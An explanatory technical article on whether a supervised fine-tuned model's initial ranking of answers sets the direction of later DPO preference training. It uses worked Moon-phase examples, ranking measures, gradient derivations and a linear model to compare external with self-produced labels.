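# Starting preference optimisation from a supervised fine-tuned model: when a positive initial ranking directs later updates

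## The two training stages and how a model's ranking of answers is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Pretraining on a very large body of writing makes it good at continuing text, but a likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train the model further before releasing it as an assistant, usually in at least two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. Preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

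Starting preference optimisation from an SFT model instead of the pretrained model is called a warm start. A common informal argument for it is that after SFT the model already ranks good answers above bad ones more often than chance, and that this head start directs later training toward the right ordering. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "ranking" means, because several measures with similar names give different results.

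The two-stage order became familiar through OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for comparisons, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the first two of these steps, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150 thousand preference pairs. In the Olmo 3 training runs of *WildTrace* (2026), the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, is 80 times smaller in the preference stage than in SFT. The order is a convention with good practical reasons behind it, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanatory articles on machine learning, points out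 that not every preference objective requires it mathematically.

### One prompt, four answers

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and four answers to it:

- **a** explains in two sentences that the Sun lights half of the Moon and that people on Earth see a changing share of that half.
- **b** gives the same explanation, correctly, somewhere in a page about the history of calendars.
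- **c** reads "Because the Moon goes round the Earth", which is true and explains little.
- **d** blames the Earth's shadow, which is wrong.

Suppose careful judges rank four answers in the order a, b, c, d. Training is meant to produce this ranking, called the target ordering.

An SFT record holds the prompt and one answer, say a. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), so an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

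$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to raise this sum for a. The record doesn't contain answers b, c and d, so the model's ordering of them is a by-product of pretraining and of whatever carries over from training on a. Length also affects the order. Because b is long, its probability is a product of many factors below one, and can easily be lower than that of the short, low-effort c. The following numbers are invented, and real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter here.

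| Answer | Place in target ordering | Probability under the SFT model | Place in the model's ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0.01 | 3 |
| c | 3 | 0.02 | 2 |
| d | 4 | 0.005 | 4 |

A preference record holds the prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Raschka points out that these labels do not mean that the chosen answer is the only valid one or that the rejected answer is entirely wrong.

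Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the four Moon answers yield six: ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd. Many datasets keep fewer pairs. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset also has four answers per prompt, which GPT-4 scored. In its common two-answer version, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the top-scored answer becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. For the Moon prompt, the pair would be ab, ac or ad, so bc, the only pair that the SFT model has in the wrong order, can never occur.

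### From comparisons to the DPO loss

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, a score for its quality, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

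The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If three in four raters prefer b to c, the reward of b exceeds that of c by $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that A beats C about 78% of the time, but real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate.

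Given a reward, the standard aim is to raise its average without moving too far from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and over answers sampled from the model $\pi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

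Ouyang and colleagues pursued this aim by training a separate network to predict the reward and then applying reinforcement learning. But the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Lambert goes through the derivation line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log\big[\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big]$. The denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so we divide it by its sum, $Z(x)$, and call the resulting distribution $q$. The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, the solution is $\pi^* = q$.

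The optimum is therefore the reference model, reweighted by reward. It does not start afresh from the rewards, and this matters for the whole argument about head starts. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write the consequence for a single pair. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, then

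$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the SFT model gives b half the probability of c, and three in four raters prefer b, then $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = 3$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal ratio of b's probability to c's is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so b moves ahead. With $\beta = 5$, the factor of 3 shrinks to about 1.25 and the ratio is 0.62, so the model still ranks c above b, even though the data is perfect and the objective is fully optimised.

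Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. With the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the quantity $\beta \log \big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less. Write $g_w$ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer and $g_l$ for that of the rejected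 one. Bradley-Terry then gives the observed preference a probability of $\sigma(g_w - g_l)$, and the DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(g_w - g_l)\big]$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the rejected one.

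### Four measures of order

Ranking accuracy, $A$, is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher probability. In the Moon example, the model ranks every pair correctly except bc, so $A = 5/6$, or 83%. Chen and colleagues use this definition for datasets with two answers per prompt. For datasets with more, they count a prompt as correct only if the model reproduces the whole order. The Moon prompt would then score zero, and a random ordering of four answers would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 2 for a single pair. Their figures for the full four-answer UltraFeedback are therefore not comparable with pairwise ones.

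They also report a length-normalised version, which replaces an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This could put the long answer b back above c. But models do not generate text according to length-normalised probabilities, so the corrected ranking may not match how likely the model is to produce each answer.

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation: correctly ordered pairs minus wrongly ordered pairs, divided by all pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement, and a random order averages zero. Without ties, the correct share is $A$ and the wrong share is $1-A$, so

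$$\tau = A - (1 - A) = 2A - 1$$

For the target order a, b, c, d and the model order a, c, b, d, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A ranking accuracy of 55% corresponds to a tau of 0.10. Accuracy is therefore better than chance exactly when tau is positive, though 0.10 makes it clearer how slight the agreement is. This tau is an average, so a model could reach it by ranking 55 out of 100 prompts' answers in perfect order and the other 45 in perfect reverse.

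Spearman's correlation compares the answers' places rather than pairs of answers. For $n$ answers without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d$ is the difference between an answer's two places. In the example, b and c are each one place off, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Because the differences are squared, one large displacement lowers the correlation more than several small ones, and ranking accuracy does not determine it. The orders b, a, d, c and a, c, d, b both have two wrong pairs out of six and a tau of 0.33, but their Spearman correlations are 0.6 and 0.4. Tau is the more natural measure here because preference data come in pairs.

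Win rate is how often a judge prefers an answer sampled from the model to one sampled from a competitor. Unlike ranking accuracy, it does not depend on a fixed list of answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. In the Moon example, the four listed answers account for 7.5% of the model's probability, so 92.5% of the time the model writes something that the ranking accuracy of 83% does not cover. Zhang and Ranganath formalise this objection by proving that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both the judges' preferences and how often the model produces each answer. Ranking accuracy does not account for how often the model produces each answer. It is still the right quantity for testing an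 argument about rankings, but a rise in it need not mean that users get better answers.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Training software commonly reports reward accuracy, which is easy to mistake for ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It compares how much the two answers' probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, while ranking accuracy compares the probabilities themselves.

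Suppose DPO training raises b from 0.01 to 0.012 and lowers c from 0.02 to 0.018. The implicit reward of b is now positive and that of c negative, so the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy. But the model still gives c one and a half times the probability of b, so the pair counts as wrong under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues regard ranking accuracy as more important in practice, because people sample answers from the model itself and not from its ratio to the reference. Rising reward accuracy during training is good evidence that the model is moving towards the labelled order, but rather poor evidence that it has reached it.

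The gap is widest at the start of DPO. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, the reference model is by default the model as it stood before DPO began. Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are therefore identical, and the logarithm of their ratio is zero for every answer. Every implicit reward is then zero, whether the SFT model orders 20% of the pairs correctly or 90%. The loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the first update gives every pair the same weight.

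### Where the labels come from

The starting ranking can also enter training through the preference labels. An external signal consists of labels that do not depend on the model being trained. They typically come from human judgments, but can also come from unit tests for code, automatic checks of numerical answers, or a separate judge model, such as GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. A self-produced signal consists of labels derived from the trained model's own probabilities, from a vote among its sampled answers, or from its judgments when prompted to compare them.

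Whether the training signal is external depends only on where the labels come from. In one set-up in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the current model writes both answers to each prompt and PairRM, a separate ranking model, picks the better one. The signal is therefore external even though the model is trained on its own answers.

Preference labels from an external judge can be wrong. The labelers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Raschka warns that labels from a judge model carry that model's biases and blind spots. But an external judge may err on different pairs from the model in training, while labels taken from the model's own probabilities always repeat its errors. For the Moon prompt, such labels would be right on five of the six pairs but wrong on bc, so DPO would push b further below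 c. Chen and colleagues see a similar danger when language models judge answers or train on their own judgments, because poor ranking accuracy can set off feedback loops that are hard to undo.

Suppose an SFT model orders 55% of pairs correctly, so its tau is 0.10, and its developers begin preference optimisation. The positive tau could mean that the updates already point toward the target ordering, or only that fewer pairs need to change places. The closed-form optimum carries the starting order forward, including the wrong pairs. What a positive tau implies about where training will end may well depend on whether the preference signal is external, and so would be the same if tau were negative, or self-produced, and so built from the starting order.

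## The argument from a positive start, and what one update does

In its strongest form, the informal argument for a head start has four premises.

1. After SFT, the model's ranking of answers correlates positively with the target ordering.
2. This correlation gives the preference update a positive inner product with the gradient of the target, which is the direction in which the target quantity rises fastest. (Two directions have a positive inner product when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.)
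3. A small enough step in a direction with a positive inner product improves the target.
4. The improved model again satisfies premise 1, so training can repeat the step until the model reaches the target ordering.

The conclusion that the starting ranking directs later training is a causal claim. One could test it by starting from a model with the reverse ranking, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the update also reverses direction. If it doesn't, something other than the ranking was setting the direction.

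Premise 1 is empirical, so we assume for now that it holds. Premise 4 requires the correlation to persist through every step, but the correlation can fade over many steps. Premises 2 and 3 concern a single update, which is simple enough to work out exactly.

### A small step in a roughly right direction

Premise 3 is a standard lemma about smooth functions. Let $J(\theta)$ be the quantity that training should raise, such as the average true quality of the answers a model samples. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the gradient $\nabla J$ by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$. Then a step of size $\eta$ in a direction $d$ satisfies

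$$J(\theta + \eta d) \;\ge\; J(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla J(\theta), d\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\|d\|^2$$

To see why, follow $J$ along the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta d$. If the gradient were constant, $J$ would change by exactly $\eta\langle \nabla J, d\rangle$. But the gradient may change by up to $Ls\eta\|d\|$ after a fraction $s$ of the way, and integrating this worst case along the line gives the last term. If the inner product is positive, the gain grows with $\eta$ and the possible loss with $\eta^2$, so $J$ rises for every step size below $2\langle \nabla J, d\rangle / (L\|d\|^2)$.

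So premise 3 is true, but the guaranteed gain is very small when $d$ is only weakly aligned with $\nabla J$. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the largest gain the lemma can guarantee is $c^2\|\nabla J\|^2/(2L)$. At a cosine of 0.1, this is 1% of the gain guaranteed under perfect alignment.

The lemma also doesn't apply directly to tau. Tau is constant except for jumps when two answers swap places, so it has no useful gradient, and $J$ has to be a smooth stand-in for it. $J$ can rise without changing the order of the answers, which leaves tau the same.

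There is a further gap between premises 1 and 3, because tau compares rankings of answers, while the inner product compares directions in parameter space, and answers share parameters. Suppose raising the score of one answer by 1 lowers the score of another by 0.8, and $J$ is the first score plus twice the second. An update aimed only at the first answer gives the two answers weights (1, 0), and the target gives them weights (1, 2). The inner product of these weights is 1, but the update changes $J$ by 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

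### The gain from an imperfect signal

The best theoretical support for premise 2 is an identity that Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Success conditioning means sampling answers from a model, keeping those that succeed, and training the model to imitate them. Developers often use it under the name "rejection sampling".

Let $\pi_0$ be the current model, $Q(y)$ the probability that answer $y$ succeeds, and $V$ the average of $Q$ over answers from $\pi_0$. The advantage of an answer is $D(y) = Q(y) - V$. By Bayes' rule, a model that imitates the successes perfectly gives answer $y$ the probability

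$$\pi_+(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{V} = \pi_0(y)\left(1 + \frac{D(y)}{V}\right)$$

Now suppose that a proxy decides which answers to keep, with its own $\tilde Q$, $\tilde V$ and $\tilde D$. The true success rate then changes by the average of $D$ under the new model. Since $D$ averages zero under $\pi_0$, only the product of the two advantages survives, and the change is $\mathrm{Cov}(D, \tilde D)/\tilde V$. Keeping the true successes would instead gain $\mathrm{Var}(D)/V$. The ratio of the two gains is

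$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the true standard}} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(\tilde Q)/\tilde V}{\mathrm{sd}(Q)/V}\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}(D, \tilde D)$$

where sd is the standard deviation over answers from $\pi_0$. The first factor compares how sharply the two standards discriminate between answers. The second is the correlation between them, and it alone decides the sign. This looks like exactly what premise 2 needs.

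Suppose the model samples only from the four answers about the Moon, a, b, c and d, in the proportions 0.04 to 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.005, and that their true success rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The filter uses the model's own confidence as a proxy, keeping each answer with 20 times the probability that the model gives it, which is 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The correlation between the proxy and true advantages is 0.80. Training on the filtered answers raises the true success rate from 65% to 77%, while filtering by the true standard would raise it to 80%.

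The ranking, however, has not improved, and tau is still 0.67. Although b is a better answer than c, the model started out giving c twice the probability of b and now gives it four times the probability. The gain in success comes entirely from a, which the model already ranked first and whose probability rose from 53% to 75%.

The gain can also be small. In one of Russo's examples, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the model picks each half the time. Even with the true standard, one round of success conditioning raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the distance to always picking the better option. A proxy that discriminates more sharply can do better than the true standard, up to a point. In another of Russo's examples, one option out of a hundred has a high average reward and the other 99 are mediocre but volatile. Keeping only results above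 a fairly high threshold finds the good option quickly, but a threshold set too high selects lucky results from the volatile options, and average performance falls.

A positive tau also does not guarantee a positive covariance. For example, suppose five equally likely answers have true success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a proxy always keeps the worst one but keeps the other four at rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The proxy orders six pairs correctly and four wrongly, so its tau is 0.2. But imitating the answers it keeps lowers the success rate from 30% to 25%, because the large error on the worst answer outweighs the smaller differences that the proxy ranks correctly.

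The more serious problem for the argument is that the correlation in the identity may not involve the model's ranking. It is the correlation between the true standard and whatever determines which answers are kept. If that is the model's own confidence, the correlation measures how well the model's ranking tracks the true standard, and premise 2 has real support. If it is a human's judgment or a unit test, the model's ranking matters only through the answers that $\pi_0$ tends to sample.

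### The first DPO gradient

DPO makes this separation unusually clean. For one preference pair, let $m = g_w - g_l$ be the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, whose derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $m$ contains only the trained model's log-probabilities. Gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

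$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \beta\,\sigma(g_l - g_w)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(g_l - g_w)$, is the weight of the pair.

Implicit rewards all start at zero, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also notes, so every pair begins with weight $\beta\,\sigma(0) = \beta/2$, regardless of how the SFT model ranks it.

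Suppose that careful judges have labelled all six pairs of Moon answers. Answer a wins three comparisons, b wins two and loses one, c wins one and loses two, and d loses all three. The first update is therefore

$$\frac{\beta}{12}\Big[3\,\nabla\log\pi(a) + \nabla\log\pi(b) - \nabla\log\pi(c) - 3\,\nabla\log\pi(d)\Big]$$

The coefficients 3, 1, −1 and −3 come from the judges alone. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The current probabilities then cancel within each pair, so the update changes the four scores exactly in proportion to these coefficients. A model that began with the order d, c, b, a would receive the same changes to the same scores. Reversing the starting order does not reverse the update, because the labels set its direction. With external labels, the argument therefore fails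 its causal test at the first step. The starting order determines only how far the scores still have to move.

DPO gives a pair the most weight when the implicit reward favours the wrong answer, as Rafailov and colleagues put it. Explanations of DPO often suggest that the weight depends instead on which answer the model currently ranks higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the weight is largest when the model currently prefers the wrong answer, which is true only if "prefers" refers to the implicit reward. In the earlier example, where training narrowed the gap between b and c but left c ahead, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43 with $\beta = 1$. The weight falls as a pair moves in the labelled direction, even if the pair is still in the wrong order. It does matter later in training, as Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could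 cause the model to degenerate.

Three other analyses help show how far the labels control the first step. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that, for a family of methods that includes DPO, a small enough gradient step on a labelled pair never lowers the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. This holds for any starting order, provided that the gradient of the score difference is not zero. The guarantee covers only the score difference for that pair. When they trained six Llama models on UltraFeedback, the scores of chosen answers sometimes fell and those of rejected answers sometimes rose.

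In the analysis by Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, one step raises the probability of an answer if its true chance of winning its comparisons exceeds the chance that the current implicit rewards predict. At the start, the predicted chance is one half for every pair, so an answer becomes more likely if it wins more than half the time, becomes less likely if it wins less often, and does not change if it never appears in the data. The choice of pairs therefore matters. If the dataset compares only the best answer with a random one of the others, the second-best answer, b, never wins. In the simple model, the first update then lowers b, c and d equally and leaves b and c in the wrong order.

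What the labels do to true quality follows from a calculation in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They take the inner product of the DPO step with the gradient of the user's true utility. If the gradients for different answers are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, then at the start the gain from one pair is approximately

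$$\frac{C\beta}{2}\,(u_w - u_l)$$

where $C$ is the squared length of a gradient, and $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the true utilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The model's confidence has dropped out.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the two utilities in every pair differ by the same amount $\Delta$, and that a share $p$ of the labels is correct. The average gain is then $\frac{C\beta}{2}\Delta\,(2p - 1)$. With external labels, $p$ is the judge's accuracy, and the model's tau does not appear in the formula. But if the labels come from the model's own ranking, $p$ is the model's ranking accuracy and $2p - 1$ is its tau. In that case premise 2 is correct, and the gain is proportional to tau, so a tau of 0.10 yields a tenth of the first-order gain that perfect labels would.

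### Pairwise losses without a reference model

The equal weights depend on the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also considers a reward without one, $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the same loss gives a pair the starting weight

$$\beta\,\frac{\pi(y_l)^\beta}{\pi(y_w)^\beta + \pi(y_l)^\beta}$$

so the starting order does enter. With $\beta = 1$, the Moon pair bc, which the model ranks wrongly, has a weight of 0.67, and the correctly ranked pair ad has a weight of 0.11. This is not how the informal argument imagines a head start, because the loss pushes hardest on pairs where the head start is missing.

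A good start can still help such a loss in another way. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that learn to score positive examples above negative ones. Their measure, AUC, is the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order, the counterpart of ranking accuracy. They show that training can enter regions where badly misordered pairs are common but produce hardly any useful movement. Different pairs' contributions may cancel, or the loss may give the worst pairs too little weight.

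Random variation between batches would normally help training escape such a region. For batches of $B$ positives and $B$ negatives, its variance in the useful direction usually shrinks like $1/B$. In the worst case it shrinks like $1/B^2$, and the lower bound on the escape time then grows like $B^2$ instead of $B$. In a one-dimensional simulation, 76% of runs escaped with the usual variance and 3% with the reduced variance.

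Training a classifier first with ordinary cross-entropy, which scores each example separately, can move it out of a bad region before pairwise training begins. Chen, Yang and colleagues found this warm-up unnecessary when the classifier already had a good start. Their results on image and text tasks are decent evidence that a starting ranking can affect whether pairwise training makes progress.

They transfer to DPO only in part. DPO weights all pairs equally at the start, so the loss doesn't neglect badly ranked pairs at the first step, though different pairs may still cancel one another. The cross-entropy warm-up trains on negative examples as well as positive ones, so a low cross-entropy loss limits the share of badly misordered pairs. SFT trains only on good answers, so a low SFT loss doesn't limit that share.

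### When the first preference step repeats SFT

One common way to build preference pairs is to take the chosen answers from an expert and the rejected ones from the model itself. Chen and Yuille (2026) do this in *Agentic-DPO*, which trains models to use tools and websites. For each expert decision, their method samples a likely mistake from the current model and trains the model to prefer the expert's action.

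For an idealised version, they prove that the first preference gradient is a multiple of the SFT gradient. Let $q$ be the distribution of expert answers, and draw the rejected answers from the reference model. In terms of the scores that determine the model's probabilities, the first gradient for a pair is $\beta/2$ times a vector with +1 at the rejected answer and −1 at the chosen one. Averaging over pairs gives

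$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q$$

So the preference stage begins by continuing SFT with a different step size. A small step along this gradient also reduces the KL divergence from the expert distribution to the model, which is a case of the smoothness lemma.

An unwelcome consequence of the formula is that a step toward the expert's answer can also help the worst answer gain on better ones. Suppose that the expert always gives answer a to the Moon question and that the model chooses among the same four answers. The first step raises the score of a and lowers the other three in proportion to their current probabilities, which are 0.13 for b, 0.27 for c and 0.07 for d. These reductions don't depend on the quality of the answers. The score of c falls most, so b catches up a little,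 but the score of d, the worst answer, falls least, so d gains on both b and c.

The starting model shapes this update by supplying the rejected answers. The update therefore demotes answers the model is likely to give, which is close to the opposite of following the model's own ranking.

The equivalence is exact only at the first step and only when rejected answers are sampled at random. In practice, Chen and Yuille draw four candidates, discard any that match the expert's action, and reject the remaining one with the highest probability under the current model. They also refresh the rejected answers during training and keep an SFT term in the loss. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, their full method raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7% with SFT to 41.4%, so a preference stage that starts in the same direction as SFT can evidently produce quite different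 results.

### A linear example with both kinds of label

The difference between external and self-produced labels is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve exactly. Each answer is described by a list of numerical features, and the model scores it by the inner product of those features with a vector $w$. The true order comes from scoring answers in the same way with another vector $t$, of length 1. If $\delta$ is the difference between two answers' features, the model ranks the pair correctly when $w\cdot\delta$ and $t\cdot\delta$ have the same sign.

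Assume that $\delta$ is an isotropic Gaussian, meaning that its coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so every direction is equally likely. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $t$. Only the part of $\delta$ in the plane of $w$ and $t$ affects the two signs. The signs differ when this part falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between the vectors, which happens with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Hence

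$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\rho) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

A cosine of 0.5 gives a tau of 0.33, so the model orders two thirds of the pairs correctly.

With correct external labels, the chosen answer minus the rejected one has the feature difference $\mathrm{sign}(t\cdot\delta)\,\delta$. The first DPO update is the average of this over all pairs, times $\beta/2$. Any component perpendicular to $t$ is as often positive as negative and averages to zero. The component along $t$ is always positive and averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80. The update is therefore

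$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;t$$

The update points exactly along the target, and $w$ does not appear in it. If the judges mislabel a random share $\varepsilon$ of pairs, the update shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its size but keeps its direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

When the labels come from the model's own scores, $w$ replaces $t$ in this calculation, so the expected update points along $w$. The table shows how a $w$ of length 1 changes after enough training to move it by half a unit.

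| Source of labels | Cosine before | Tau before | Cosine after | Tau after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| External | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's own scores | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Model's own scores | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

With external labels, the model that starts with a mostly wrong ranking also improves, and its tau rises by 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the model with the better start. Moving another half unit brings its cosine to 0.5, which is where the other model began. The better start therefore saves one unit of movement here, but both models move in the same direction.

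When the model that starts at 0.5 is trained on its own labels, its ranking does not improve, although its update has a positive inner product with $t$. Premise 3 is still true. If $J$ is the inner product $w\cdot t$, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but only because $w$ has grown longer. A longer $w$ makes the model more confident about every pair, including the third of pairs that it ranks wrongly. The cosine would be a fairer target because it ignores length. Its gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so its inner product with the self-labelled update is zero. The inner product in premise 2 was therefore positive because of the chosen target, not because the ranking was good.

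The exact standstill depends on the features varying equally in all directions. Suppose one of two features has four times the variance of the other, and the model starts at $w = (0.5, 0.87)$. Self-labelled training now turns $w$ toward the more variable feature. If that feature determines true quality, half a unit of training raises tau from 0.55 to 0.68. If the other feature determines quality, the same training lowers tau from 0.45 to 0.32. Tau starts clearly positive in both cases, but the direction it moves depends on whether the largest differences between answers are differences in quality, and the starting tau gives no information about that.

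### A published analysis of the first updates

The published work most similar to this example is *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* by Im and Li (2024). They use DPO to train a Llama 2 model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement, such as one expressing openness to new ideas. The correct answers come from an existing dataset, so the signal is external. Their theory covers only training the last layer.

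Im and Li show that the first update is proportional to the average features of the "Yes" statements minus those of the "No" statements. As in the linear example, the model's initial decision boundary does not affect this update. They then give a lower bound on how quickly the boundary turns toward this difference. Let $\phi$ be the initial cosine between the boundary and the difference. If the statements of each kind are similar enough to one another, the guaranteed increase in the cosine over the early steps is proportional to the number of steps and, apart from a small correction, to $1 - \phi$. The guaranteed increase is therefore about three times as large when the cosine starts at −0.5 as when it starts at 0.5.

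A positive start does appear in Im and Li's next theorem, which gives a lower bound on accuracy and assumes that $\phi$ is at least zero. This assumption helps to guarantee where the boundary will be after a limited number of steps. The bound on the turning does not need it. Their results therefore support the idea that a positive start shortens the distance left to cover, but count against the idea that it supplies the direction.

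### How the start can still matter

Even with perfect external labels, the starting model can still influence training in four ways. Only the first resembles the informal argument.

When the model supplies the labels, its own ranking sets the direction of the update. Jin and colleagues describe methods that sample several answers and treat the most likely as the winner and the least likely as the loser. Under the simplifying assumptions above, the first-order gain in quality is then positive when the model's ranking is better than chance, but the gain may come from the model becoming more confident in the same ranking.

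DPO's usual recipe draws the answers for comparison from the SFT model, and judges can label only the answers they see. With the invented probabilities for the Moon prompt, four samples would include both b and c about once in 430 tries. External labels could correct that pair, but judges would very rarely see it. Coverage matters here, and it differs from ranking because a model may give a good answer enough probability to be sampled while ranking a bad one above it.

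The optimum of the objective also depends on the starting order through the reference term, so that order can persist in the final model even though it does not affect the weights used in the first update.

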